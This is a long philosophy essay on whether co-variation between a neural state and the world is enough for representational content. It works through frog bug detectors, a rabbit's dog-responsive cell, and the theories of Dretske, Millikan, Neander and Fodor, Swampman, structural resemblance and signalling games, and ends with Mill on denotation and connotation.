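In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues published recordings from the nerve fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. One kind of fibre responded best to a small dark object moving in the frog's field of view, and these fibres became known as "bug detectors". Philosophers have argued about them ever since, because the small dark moving things in a pond are mostly flies, and flies are food, so a fibre that tracks any one of these also tracks the other two.

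*Fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* are still different contents, because states with these contents would be correct in different circumstances. If the frog snaps at a dark pellet of frog food, a state meaning *fly* was wrong, but a state meaning *food* was right. If it snaps at a piece of lead shot, only a state meaning *small dark moving thing* was right. The argument against sufficiency is that the fibre co-varies equally well with all of these properties in the frog's normal surroundings, so co-variation doesn't determine which of them the fibre represents.

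A defender can reply that the pellet and the lead shot solve the problem. On the lawlike version, co-variation includes what would happen in cases that never arise in the pond, and in those cases the properties don't occur together. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, cites work by Jörg-Peter Ewert showing that a toad will go for any elongated object that moves lengthwise at the right speed. On this view, the toad's state would be about elongated moving things, whether or not they are edible.

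Co-variation gives a definite answer, that the toad's state represents long moving things. The awkward consequence is that a toad that spends its life lunging at inedible objects in a laboratory has never misperceived anything, since each object was long and moving. This content also explains less of the toad's success than we might want. Toads that lunge at long moving things stay alive because enough of those things are food, so the explanation has to mention food. A defender might accept this and say that food belongs in the explanation of why toads have such a state, not in the state's content.

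There are also pairs of properties that no experiment can separate. Rønning uses the example of *triangular* and *trilateral*. Every figure with three angles has three sides, so any state that co-varies with one property co-varies with the other, in every possible case and on every version of co-variation. Yet it seems possible to think that a figure has three sides without having thought about its angles. Rønning takes Fodor to favour the reply that these thoughts have parts: one contains a symbol for angles and the other a symbol for sides, and angles and sides do not always occur together. This may work for a person's thoughts, but not for a single nerve fibre, which has no such parts. Still, if nothing the frog does depends on the difference between two contents, it isn't obvious that a theory must choose between them.

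### Leaves, heartbeats and the permissive reply

The arguments so far allow that the cell represents something. A different worry is that if co-variation is enough for content, there is far too much content about:

1. If carrying information is enough for representing, then everything that carries information represents.
2. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, green leaves carry information about past sunlight, and tree rings carry information about age.
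3. These things don't represent anything.
4. Therefore, carrying information isn't enough for representing.

Rønning calls the view that everything is meaningful "pan-semanticism" and holds that any acceptable theory must avoid it. The problem is even worse for the statistical version of co-variation, because statistical dependence is symmetric, so the dog would also represent the firing of the cell. A causal theorist can avoid this by allowing only effects to represent their causes. But the leaves and the heartbeat are effects, so they would still count as representations.

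We could deny that there is a problem by calling every information-carrying state a representation, leaves included, and accepting that a representation in this sense can't be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe this as the least restrictive way scientists use the word. They say it is fairly common in machine learning, where any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data.

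This usage is more sensible than philosophers sometimes allow. A researcher who calls the activity in a network's hidden layer a representation of the input can ask whether it keeps all the information the task requires, and whether it discards the rest. Those are good mathematical questions, and researchers can answer them without first deciding what representation really is. The usage also links representation to something we can measure. If a cell's activity carried no information about dogs in any circumstances, it would be hard to see why anyone should call it a representation of dogs.

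Co-variation alone has trouble accounting for error. Baker and colleagues compare two people looking at the same scene, one of them wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. At first, the person with the glasses reaches to the left for things that are on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system has misrepresented where things are. But flipping an image loses no information, since anyone who knows about the flip can undo it, so the two people's visual states carry the same amount of information about the scene. The amount of information therefore doesn't distinguish the person who misrepresents the scene from the one who doesn't.

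The permissive usage also gives up the idea that a state has one particular content, and it explains little about hallucination or imagination, where there may be no present stimulus for the state to depend on. These limits don't make the usage wrong, but someone who adopts it will still want to know why the person with the glasses, in missing the cup, made a kind of error that a leaf can't make, and will need another word for that difference.

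### Wrong in the same way every time

When a fox triggers the rabbit's cell, the mistake, if it is one, is occasional. Mendelovici argues that a state might instead be wrong in the same way every time it occurs, which she calls reliable misrepresentation. She compares this to a bad exam. People sometimes claim that the SAT, an admissions test for American colleges, gives a student much the same score at every sitting but predicts success in college poorly. If so, it must measure something, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income, but not what its designers intended.

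Her main example is colour. Some philosophers think that nothing in the world has the colours that things appear to have. If they are right, a ripe tomato still looks red every time we see it, because our experience tracks how its surface reflects light. You could still find your car by looking for something red in the car park. Colour experience would therefore be false even though it is steady and useful.

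Mendelovici argues that colour experiences could track ways of reflecting light but represent a different property, one that nothing has. This would be impossible if tracking a property in good conditions were enough to represent it, because colour experiences would then represent ways of reflecting light, and they would be true. She directs the argument at theories that add further requirements to tracking, such as that the tracking was useful to the animal's ancestors. If it succeeds against those theories, it also succeeds against the view that co-variation alone is enough.

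The argument depends on whether such a case is possible, and she gives two reasons for not letting a theory rule it out. First, it would explain some odd patterns of success and failure. We can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, and we can tell materials apart by lifting them, but we may also wrongly infer that the dictionary would be hard to lift on the moon. This makes sense if the feeling of heaviness represents a property the book has by itself but tracks a relation between the book and the Earth. Second, a tracking theory makes it too easy to prove that colours exist. We would expect to have to examine the surfaces of things to find out whether they do, but on a tracking theory it would be enough to notice that we have experiences of red and that they are useful.

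Artiga, defending theories that base content on natural selection, replies that they allow for states that are nearly always false. When air moves fast enough across the fine hairs at the rear of a cockroach's abdomen, certain neurons fire and the cockroach runs. Usually there is no predator. On Artiga's view the firing still means that there is one, because the occasional real predator explains why cockroaches have the mechanism. A toad that grows up in a laboratory on a diet of moving pellets could likewise be wrong all its life.

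In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) accepts the point about false alarms and tightens her definition so that every application of the state must be false. She is not troubled by the toads, because if they lived on pellets for enough generations, the pellets would explain why the mechanism survived. The theory would then imply that the toads' states were about pellets and were true. She is interested in "clean" cases, where the error is useful and lasts from one generation to the next.

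Artiga agrees that his theory excludes those cases, but he doesn't count this as an objection. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, then it can't be selected because of something it doesn't represent. He calls this "just a different way of stating the theory". Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable no matter how directly it follows from a theory. She describes an "I'm Psychic Theory", on which I imagine something if and only if it is true. This theory implies that whatever I imagine is true, and saying that the implication merely restates the theory would not defend it.

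Artiga and Mendelovici disagree about whether it is strange to infer that something existed from the fact that we represent it. Artiga thinks scientists routinely make such inferences. In the debate over whether the fear of spiders is innate, sceptics have objected that only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Artiga thinks both sides assume that an innate fear would require enough poisonous spiders in the past. Mendelovici thinks they assume only that an innate fear must have been useful, and an inaccurate representation can be useful.

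Whoever is right about natural selection, Artiga's reply does not help someone who relies on co-variation alone. The cockroach's neurons co-vary much better with fast-moving air than with predators. Artiga can say that their firing means *predator* only because he also appeals to their history. Without that history, the firing would be about moving air and would almost always be correct.

A defender of co-variation would do better to deny that the clean cases are possible. They could say that colour experiences represent ways of reflecting light, even if we thought otherwise. They could also say that the feeling of heaviness correctly represents that the dictionary is hard to lift here, and that our mistake is to infer something about the moon. Mendelovici allows that explanations like this may turn out to be right, but objects that a theory of content shouldn't settle the matter before anyone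 has looked at the evidence. Her objection is reasonable, but it is weaker than a counterexample and won't persuade anyone who already thinks that experience represents what it tracks.

### Hutto and Myin

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject informational content altogether, at least for simple minds. They defend radical enactivism, the view that basic forms of cognition, such as seeing something and reaching for it, involve no content. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, sums up their main argument as the claim that relations of co-variance are perfectly acceptable to science but don't constitute content. Spelled out a little, it runs:

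1. A state with content represents things as being a certain way, and they might not be that way.
2. When one thing merely co-varies with another, neither of them represents the other as being any way at all.
3. Co-variation is the only kind of information that a scientific account of simple minds may assume at the outset.
4. Therefore, such an account can't assume that there is any informational content.

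Hutto and Myin call the difficulty of getting from co-variation to content the Hard Problem of Content. A 2016 review of their book *Radicalizing Enactivism* quotes their statement of the problem: "informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism". The problem also affects theories on which a brain system gives signals their meaning by using them. According to another review of the book, if co-variation isn't content, the world contains no natural meanings for such a system to pick up and use. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin argue that their view has an advantage because anyone who does without content in basic cognition no longer has to solve the problem. They think that content arrives later, with social practices such as language.

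Isaac would presumably object to the claim that co-varying things represent nothing, but he may not really disagree with Hutto and Myin. The content he finds in correlations is natural meaning, which can't be false, and they are asking about states that can be false.

Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that philosophers solved the problem long ago, and that the satisfactory solutions don't rely merely on information as co-variance. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard, because they demand that content in simple minds be built out of co-variance but don't demand this of language. If they applied the same standard to both, he argues, they would have to accept representations in simple minds or conclude that nothing has any meaning, including language. The blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* objects that their talk of contentless signs sounds much like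 the syntactic theory of mind that Stephen Stich proposed in the early 1980s, and that Stich had more excuse because theories based on biological function had yet to appear.

The charge of a double standard is a serious objection to the view that simple minds lack content, but it doesn't show that co-variation is enough for content. Miłkowski agrees with Hutto and Myin that co-variation alone is not content, but they disagree about whether science can add anything to it that would make it content.

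### Undetermined content, or none

The arguments about the retinal image and the fly show that even if the cell represents something, co-variation doesn't determine what. The argument about leaves and heartbeats, like Hutto and Myin's, is meant to show that a state can co-vary with something and have no content. The argument about foxes can support either conclusion. It shows that "dog" and "dog or fox" are both still possible contents, but anyone who thinks that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent can also use it to argue that, on the strict definition, the cell represents nothing. In Mendelovici's cases, co-variation does pick out a fairly definite content, but she thinks it may be the wrong one.

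Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the others. Suppose somebody found a measure that always assigned the content "dog" to the rabbit's cell, and never "fox", "dog or fox" or "doggish image". The same measure might assign "twelve years" to a tree stump, even though the stump does not represent anything. Or suppose we required that an animal use a state to guide its behaviour before the state could count as a representation. That would exclude the stump and include the rabbit's cell, but we would still not know whether the cell had misrepresented the fox.

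## What has to be added to co-variation, and do the additions work?

Most philosophers who want to rescue the approach keep some form of co-variation and add a condition. The least ambitious condition counts only normal circumstances, so the rabbit's cell represents whatever makes it fire in those circumstances. Stampe proposed a version of this in 1977. Suppose that all 30 foxes that set off the cell were far away or hard to see in the dusk, and that in good light at close range the cell fires only for dogs. Then the firing means *dog*, and the foxes cause errors. If the cell also fired for some foxes in plain view, we could conclude that it represents something broader, such as any member of the dog family.

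The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several problems with this. Even in good light, the cell's firing co-varies with the image on the retina as well as with the dog, and its content could still be *dog in good light*. Fodor raised the more awkward question of why a firing at dusk should mean the same as a firing at noon. The facts about what causes the cell to fire fit equally well with its meaning *dog* at noon and *dog or fox* at dusk. We need a reason to treat noon as the normal case, especially as rabbits do much of their feeding at dawn and dusk. The obvious reason is that the cell performs its function properly at noon, but this assumes that it has a function.

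### Learning what a state is for

The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure. People can use the same tube as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge, so what it measures depends on its function as well as on what affects it. A thing can also fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even when it can't secrete any. Functions appealed to Dretske because a state whose function is to carry information can fail to carry it.

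In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state acquires its function during a learning period. A teacher trains an animal until some inner state responds to dogs but not to foxes or stuffed toys. If a fox triggers the state after the training ends, the state is in error. Suppose our rabbit grows up in a pen that the keeper opens to dogs but never to foxes. In the pen, the cell's firing guarantees that a dog is present. The day after the rabbit leaves, a fox triggers the cell, and the cell misrepresents something for the first time.

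Fodor objected that learning seldom has a clear end. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and nothing marks the point at which their mistakes stop being part of learning the word and start being misuses of it. His other objection is more serious. If the keeper had let a fox into the pen on the final morning, the cell would have fired for it. So the cell had come to respond to dogs or foxes, even though no fox had turned up. We can't answer that the keeper was trying to teach the rabbit about dogs, because that would explain the cell's content by the content of the keeper's intentions.

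A defender might improve the training by including foxes and changing the rabbit's responses until the cell stops firing at them. This helps with foxes in plain view, but the cell will still make mistakes later, perhaps with a fox at an odd angle. A fox at that angle would presumably have set it off on the last morning of training too, since whatever can cause an error after training could have caused the same firing during it.

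Dretske changed the theory in 1986 after thinking about some marine bacteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these bacteria contain tiny magnets, which point them towards magnetic north and so guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. This is a natural case of error only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are performing it perfectly.

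Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. This is a better reply than it may seem to the claim that the rabbit's cell means "doggish image or doggish sound". If the rabbit can learn that the smell of wet fur or the jingle of a collar also goes with dogs, the list of signs keeps changing, but they are all still signs of dogs. The cell's function therefore could not be to indicate any fixed list of signs. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. It also has the unwelcome consequence that an animal born with working sight, but unable to learn in this way, could never misperceive anything. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content.

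### Control over behaviour

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) still relies on learning, but the consequences of behaviour replace the teacher. For example, a rat might be in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no effect on bar pressing. As the rat gets food for pressing when the light is on, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicates the light. On Dretske's view, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents it.

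Suppose the rabbit's cell at first has no connection to its legs, and that a connection forms and grows stronger as the rabbit repeatedly bolts and gets away. The cell then represents the thing it indicated that made bolting worthwhile. If both dogs and foxes hunt the local rabbits, the cell represents *dog or fox*, and a firing caused by a fox is correct. If the local foxes don't hunt rabbits, and only escapes from dogs have strengthened the connection, it would be natural to say that the firing means *dog*. Two rabbits could then have cells that fire for the same animals but differ in content, because different encounters gave the cells control over the rabbits' legs.

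Dretske's strict definition of indicating doesn't allow the second verdict. With foxes about, the cell never indicated dogs, so it can't have gained its control *because* it did. A looser definition would let it indicate dogs, but it would then indicate many other things too, and what it represented would depend on which of them explains the learning. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to join correlation with function fails, although he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

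A rabbit that bolts correctly the first time it sees a dog has learned nothing, so on Dretske's account its cell has no content of the relevant kind. Dretske can reply that he was explaining only the kind of content that helps explain why an animal behaves as it does, and that inborn reflexes need a different explanation. This reply is consistent, but it leaves innate perception without an account.

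On Dretske's theories, co-variation still restricts what a state can represent, because the state must have indicated that thing while it was acquiring its function. Learning selects one of the things the state indicated, which is why the same pattern of firing can have different contents in different animals.

### Natural selection and the user of the signal

Natural selection can give functions to unlearned states. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories describes a hypothetical population of rabbits in which a mutation produces neurons that fire in the presence of dogs and make the rabbits freeze. Rabbits with these neurons survive more often and pass them on, until the whole population has them. On the usual account, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that caused them to be selected. A heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make thumping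 noises, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and the noises did not.

Theories that base content on such functions are called teleosemantic. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed one of the best-known, starting in 1984. She treats a representation as a message between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving has saved beavers when there was danger at the place and time of the slap, so the slap means that there is danger there and then. Papineau (2016) similarly argues in *Teleosemantics* that the content of a monkey's alarm call depends on how the monkeys that hear it respond.

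Millikan's rule is roughly that a state represents the condition that had to hold for its consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers still exist. She calls this the "Normal" way, though it doesn't have to be what usually happens. Signals can also vary systematically with what they represent. The length and direction of a honeybee's waggle dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so a rule that links dances to places can give a meaning to a dance that no bee has performed before.

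In the rabbit, the consumer is whatever turns the cell's firing into running. Running helped ancestral rabbits when a predator was nearby, so the firing means something like *predator here, now*. This is true if the cell fires at a hungry fox but false if it fires at a harmless spaniel. The experimenter's label was wrong, but for a different reason than we first suspected.

Such a state may nearly always be false. Suppose that six of every 1,000 things the rabbit comes across are animals that would catch it if it stayed put, and that three of these six are among the 120 things that set off the cell. When the cell fires, the probability of real danger is 3/120, or 0.025, while the probability of a dog is 0.75. *Dog* also does better than *danger* on the other three measures used earlier, with 0.29 bits of average mutual information against about 0.004, a log ratio of 2.9 bits against 2.1,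 and a probability of firing of 0.9 against 0.5. The content is still danger, because dogs mattered to the rabbit's ancestors only when they were dangerous.

Selection would preserve such an unreliable alarm because it does the rabbit more good than harm. If being caught is as bad as 100 sprints, the three captures the cell prevents would be as bad as 300 sprints, and the cell triggers only 120. Artiga makes the general point that animals tend to produce many false alarms when missing a threat is far worse than a false alarm.

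Co-variation is still part of the explanation. If the rabbit made its 120 sprints at random, they would prevent an average of only 0.72 captures, a benefit of 72, and the harm from sprinting would outweigh it. The cell is beneficial overall because its firing raises the probability of danger from 0.006 to 0.025. This small statistical dependence helps explain why the cell is there, but it doesn't single out danger as the content. The content can even outlast the dependence. On an island that has recently lost all its predators, the firing would still mean *predator*, at least until the cell lost its function after many generations, as an emu's wings have lost the function of flight.

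People who otherwise agree dispute whether this gives co-variation enough of a role. Shea argues that consumers need information, and that Millikan's theory should therefore include an explicit condition on what a state carries information about. Millikan replies in *An Input Condition for Teleosemantics?* (2007). In her later work, she argues that representations produced in the Normal way always carry natural information about their contents, though not in Dretske's strict sense.

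### What the rabbit's eyes can respond to

Critics think that Millikan's theory assigns contents that are too far from anything the animal can detect. In 1992 Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a pleasant brain state that occurs in response to red things. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red of the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that a place is free of snorf. But a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and it will walk up to a crowd of them if someone plants a red flag in the middle.

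Millikan accepts the consequence. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it. If it had to, a tortoise could never represent anything as nutritious, because nutritiousness is invisible. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. That would matter if we assigned contents to show that behaviour is reasonable, but a scientist studying kimu vision would want to know what the kimus' eyes were detecting.

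Karen Neander's theory gives the answer such a scientist would expect. She holds that a sensory state represents what the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. Responding to something means being caused by it to do something, and no system can have been selected for a sensitivity it never had. The kimu state therefore means *red*. Light from an animal affects a rabbit's eyes according to the animal's size, outline and movement, not its species or appetite, so the rabbit's cell means something like *medium-sized four-legged shape moving there*. The 30 foxes therefore cause no errors, but the cell would misrepresent if a brain injury made it fire at a haystack.

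To keep the retinal image from being the content, Neander adds that the visual system was selected for responding to images as a means of responding to shapes in the field, and not the other way round. Critics have asked whether she is entitled to this addition. Peter Schulte thinks it is consistent with the rest of her theory but gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell, and he has proposed a modified version. In a forthcoming paper, Lance Balthazar raises problems for Schulte's version, based on the chemistry of colour and the way colours look constant as the light changes.

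Requiring causation also creates a problem. Todd Ganson points out that some visual cues to distance are statistically related to it but not caused by it, yet we seem to see distance. Neander has to explain how a state based on such cues can represent distance when distance didn't cause the state. So whether a theory requires causal or only statistical co-variation affects which contents it can allow.

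### Dogs and dog look-alikes

Fodor doubted that selection could supply definite contents. Every dog that ever hunted a rabbit also looked like a dog, so rabbits that responded to anything that looked like a dog survived just as well as rabbits that responded to dogs. The history of births and deaths is the same under either description. Fodor suspected that when we say evolution selected the cell *for* detecting dogs, we are treating selection as though it had intentions.

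Millikan and Neander have replied that real dogs eat rabbits but look-alikes don't, so an explanation of why the cell spread has to mention dogs. But dogs are predators, which is why they eat rabbits, and in 1993 Nicholas Agar argued that the explanation should therefore mention predators with certain characteristics. So *dog* is no longer the obvious answer, even for those who think selection can fix content.

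Neander used antelopes to illustrate the source of the trouble. Suppose a change in the shape of their haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can climb to higher ground, where they find better pasture, grow healthier and leave more offspring. The new haemoglobin was selected because it did *all* of these things. The rabbit's cell likewise spread because it responded to a certain shape, which belonged to an animal, which would have eaten the rabbit. Neander takes the content from the beginning of this sequence and Millikan from the end. Each has a principled answer to Fodor, but their principles conflict, and we can't use the history of selection to choose between them.

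Millikan also has to stop the content from becoming too detailed. Running didn't help an ancestral rabbit if a second fox was waiting at the burrow, so perhaps the firing means *predator here and none at the burrow*. She replies to objections of this kind that the producer would need access to signs that carried such detailed information, and that there aren't any. This reply is sensible, but it makes the content depend partly on what reaches the rabbit's eyes, which is where Neander thought we should look.

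Another doubt is whether natural selection could shape individual cells. It can plausibly affect the size and folding of a brain, but it can't have given anyone an innate representation of skyscrapers. Most defenders of these theories therefore allow other sources of function. Learning can play a role similar to selection, and Millikan holds that a new state can derive its function from the function of the mechanism that produced it.

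### A rabbit with no history

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. The duplicate, called Swampman, talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if content depends on history, none of his states is about anything.

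We can also imagine a duplicate of the rabbit. Its cell would fire for the same dogs and foxes and make it run in the same way. Every lawlike dependence between the cell and the world would be the same as in the original. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, the original's firing has content and the duplicate's has none, so co-variation and present-day use together are not sufficient for content.

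This seems plainly wrong to many people, more so for Swampman than for the rabbit. If Swampman is conscious, then presumably something can look red to him, and that experience already has content. Defenders of historical theories can deny that he is conscious, or deny that consciousness requires content, but each answer has drawbacks.

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. Before chemists discovered what water was, people might have found it easy to imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but on a widely held view there couldn't be any. Similarly, content might turn out to depend on history even though that isn't part of our ordinary idea of it. Other biological categories depend on history too. For example, an animal that merely happened to be physically identical to your child wouldn't be your offspring. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what content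 is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that someone who admits that a contentful Swampman is even possible can no longer claim to have reduced content to selection.

Shea concedes that Swampman's states would have no settled contents at first, but holds that they would acquire them as Swampman interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results (Landau and Keren 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). Landau and Keren are interested in this answer because large language models have no evolutionary history either.

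Another option is to change the notion of function. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. The duplicate rabbit's cell would then have a function from its first moment, and so could have content. Other philosophers have heavily criticised this account, but it fits better with the idea that content explains behaviour. The rabbit and its duplicate escape from the same dogs by the same means, so it is odd to explain only one escape by what a cell represented.

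### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory without functions or history. His idea, which he published in 1987 and refined over the next few years, was that errors depend on correct uses and correct uses don't depend on errors. For the rabbit's cell to mean *dog*, three conditions have to hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the cell to fire.
2. If anything else actually causes it to fire, it does so only because dogs do, while dogs' causing it doesn't depend in that way on the other thing.
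3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't a matter of one connection having come first and given rise to the other.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but nobody thinks salivating is a thought about food.

The theory seems to imply that the rabbit's cell represents *dog*. Foxes set off the cell only because they look like dogs. If dogs no longer set it off, foxes wouldn't either, but a rabbit with sharper eyes could stop responding to foxes and still respond to dogs. A firing caused by a fox is therefore an error, however many foxes there are, and the duplicate from the swamp makes the same errors as the original. This addition stays closer to co-variation than the others because it adds only a relation among the laws connecting things in the world with the cell, without requiring learning,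 ancestors or users.

The first difficulty, which Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994, is that current from an electrode will make a cell fire whether or not dogs make it fire. That connection doesn't depend on dogs, so the second condition fails and the cell doesn't mean *dog*. Since an experimenter could presumably produce almost any brain event this way, the theory might apply to hardly any real brain. The word "actually" in the second condition gives Fodor some protection, because most rabbits never have an electrode put in their brains. But a cell that meant *dog* on Monday would then lose its meaning on Tuesday when the experimenter switched on the current, and it seems unlikely that the current would take away the meaning of all the cell's other firings.

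The image on the retina poses at least as serious a problem. Suppose for simplicity that dogs activate the cell only by producing a single type of image. If that image stopped activating the cell, dogs would stop activating it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop activating the cell, while the old image would still activate it. The connection between dogs and the cell therefore depends on the connection between the image and the cell, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the cell represents the image.

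Real animals detect dogs through many images, sounds and smells, but this doesn't solve the problem. If one image stopped working, the others would still connect dogs with the cell, so the dogs' connection doesn't depend on any single image. But the images' connections with the cell don't depend on dogs in the required way either. So there is no basic law on which the others depend, and by the three conditions the cell represents nothing.

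The theory also requires that the animal not respond to two things in exactly the same way. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called by the same name, jade. Anything that stopped either mineral from causing thoughts of jade would have stopped the other as well. Because this dependence runs both ways, the thought couldn't have meant either mineral under the theory. It couldn't have meant jade in general either, since the connection between jade in general and the thought depends on the connections for the two minerals as much as they depend on it. The same would be true of a rabbit that couldn't tell foxes from small dogs by sight.

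The deepest worry is about why the dependence should hold. A neuron's firing is an electrical and chemical event that many things might cause, so why would a fox be able to cause it only because a dog can? Answering that the firing means *dog* and the rabbit mistakes the fox for one would be circular, because the meaning was supposed to come from the dependence. A defender can fairly reply that the theory requires only that the dependence exist and doesn't have to explain it. But that leaves little reason to expect the dependence in a rabbit, where the same sensitivity to shape would explain the response to both animals.

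### Maps and signals

Some philosophers appeal to structural resemblance instead of co-variation. The points on a map, for example, stand in relations that match the relations among the towns in a region. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave a standard definition in 2004. One thing corresponds structurally to another if their parts can be paired one to one so that whenever a certain relation holds between two parts of the first, a certain relation holds between their partners in the second. Robert Cummins has argued that content rests on such a match. Others think the match explains only *how* something is represented, and that information or function must explain what is represented.

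A single cell that either fires or doesn't has almost no structure to match with anything. A sheet of cells would do better if neighbouring cells fired for animals in neighbouring directions. The pattern could then represent where the animals were, but that wouldn't make it represent them as dogs. Also, with enough parts and enough freedom in pairing them, almost anything corresponds to almost anything else, so a theory has to require that the system use the match. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, therefore require a mechanism that is sensitive to whether its information is correct, for example by checking several sources for consistency.

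Shea's theory allows for both correlation and correspondence. It starts from an outcome that meets two requirements. The system can produce it in response to different inputs and in different conditions, and natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised it. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the first requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just meets it. The system must also produce the outcome by using internal states that correlate with, or correspond to, relevant things around it. If the rabbit escapes from animals that it sees or hears, over different kinds of ground, and escaping has kept rabbits like it alive, its cell probably qualifies. Whichever correlation explains the escapes would determine the cell's content, and that is most plausibly the correlation with dangerous animals. Some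 critics find the requirements too weak, and it is doubtful whether Shea has avoided Millikan's problem of over-detailed contents.

Brian Skyrms approached the question using signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the simplest game, a sender sees which of two situations holds and sends one of two signals, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses one of two actions. Both players gain if the action suits the situation. The signals mean nothing at the start, but if the players repeat whatever has worked, they can develop a code without agreeing on one. The players don't need minds, so we can treat the rabbit's eye as the sender and its legs as the receiver. Skyrms measures a signal's informational content by how much it changes the probabilities of the situations.

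Co-variation still supplies the content in Skyrms's theory, and the shared payoff explains how the co-variation came about. But as with other probabilistic accounts, a firing caused by a harmless spaniel doesn't count as false.

### Information that nothing uses

If every connection leading out of the rabbit's cell were cut, the cell would still fire for the same animals. Its mutual information with dogs would be unchanged, but nothing in the rabbit would respond to its firing. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that represents it, in the sense of playing a role sensitive to content. For a state to represent something, Wu requires that it be directed at that thing, that later processes use it according to what it is about, and that the system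 itself be organised so that a mismatch counts as a failure.

Everyone discussed above who adds functions or users to co-variation can accept Wu's point about the severed cell. Wu also makes the more controversial claim that the main theories all explain how a system first came to have representations by using concepts that apply only to systems that already have them. Wu's example is Dretske's learning period, because a state can acquire its function during that period only if the system already has the right causal and functional organisation.

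This is a strong objection if that organisation includes representations, but it isn't obvious that it does. In the 1988 theory, the rabbit needs a cell that responds to animals, a possible connection with its legs, and some process that strengthens the connection after an escape. We can describe all of these without mentioning what anything is about. Wu could answer that the result still falls short of the three requirements, because the rabbit has no way of registering that the fox wasn't a dog. That may be true, but it would show that Dretske had explained something simpler than the representations Wu has in mind, not that he had assumed what he set out to explain.

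### Why nobody has won

No addition to co-variation is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories reports that no approach is commonly accepted as separating the causes that fix content from those that don't without making semantic assumptions, and that attempts keep threatening "to smuggle in semantic elements". The keeper's intentions were such an element in the learning story, as was the rabbit's mistaking the fox for a dog in Fodor's. Some philosophers have concluded that the whole project failed. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains blog, reports that three people connected with Rutgers University described this as the accepted view there. The post disagrees, arguing that the theories made real progress even though they didn't solve every problem.

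The theories that best avoid semantic assumptions still conflict with one another. Appealing to a history of selection or learning makes it easy to say when a cell has malfunctioned, but it leaves the duplicate rabbit's states without content. A theory that doesn't use history can give both rabbits' states the same content, but it needs another account of what the cell is supposed to do. Philosophers also use content to explain different things. *Predator* is a better answer than *moving shape* for explaining why running was a good idea, but a worse one for explaining how the rabbit sees.

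Simple animals may not settle the matter. Karl Bergman argues that the content of a state like the frog's is somewhat indeterminate, in the same harmless way as the meaning of a vague word, and that this explains why philosophers have never agreed on it. He thinks there are good reasons to suppose that human beliefs don't have this problem. If the content of the rabbit's cell is also indeterminate, an experimenter could know everything about the cell's connections, uses and ancestry and still have no single correct label for what it represents.

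## How do denotation and connotation theories differ from co-variation accounts?

The label an experimenter puts on a cell is an ordinary word, and philosophers have long disagreed about the meaning of ordinary words. According to denotation theories, "dog" means the animals it applies to. According to connotation theories, it means a set of attributes, such as being a mammal that barks, and it applies to whatever has them. Both kinds of theory are mainly about what sort of thing a meaning is, while a co-variation account like Usher's is about how a state comes to mean something, so they are not simply rival theories of the same thing.

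### Mill on what names denote and connote

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished denotation from connotation in *A System of Logic* (1843), in a section reproduced in The Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation*. A word denotes the things it applies to and connotes the attributes something must have for the word to apply. "White" denotes every white thing, including snow, paper and sea foam, and connotes whiteness. Mill's use of "connote" has nothing to do with a word's emotional overtones. He thought that "man" connotes having a body, animal life, rationality and a certain outward form. If explorers found animals as rational as we are but shaped like elephants, we wouldn't call them men.

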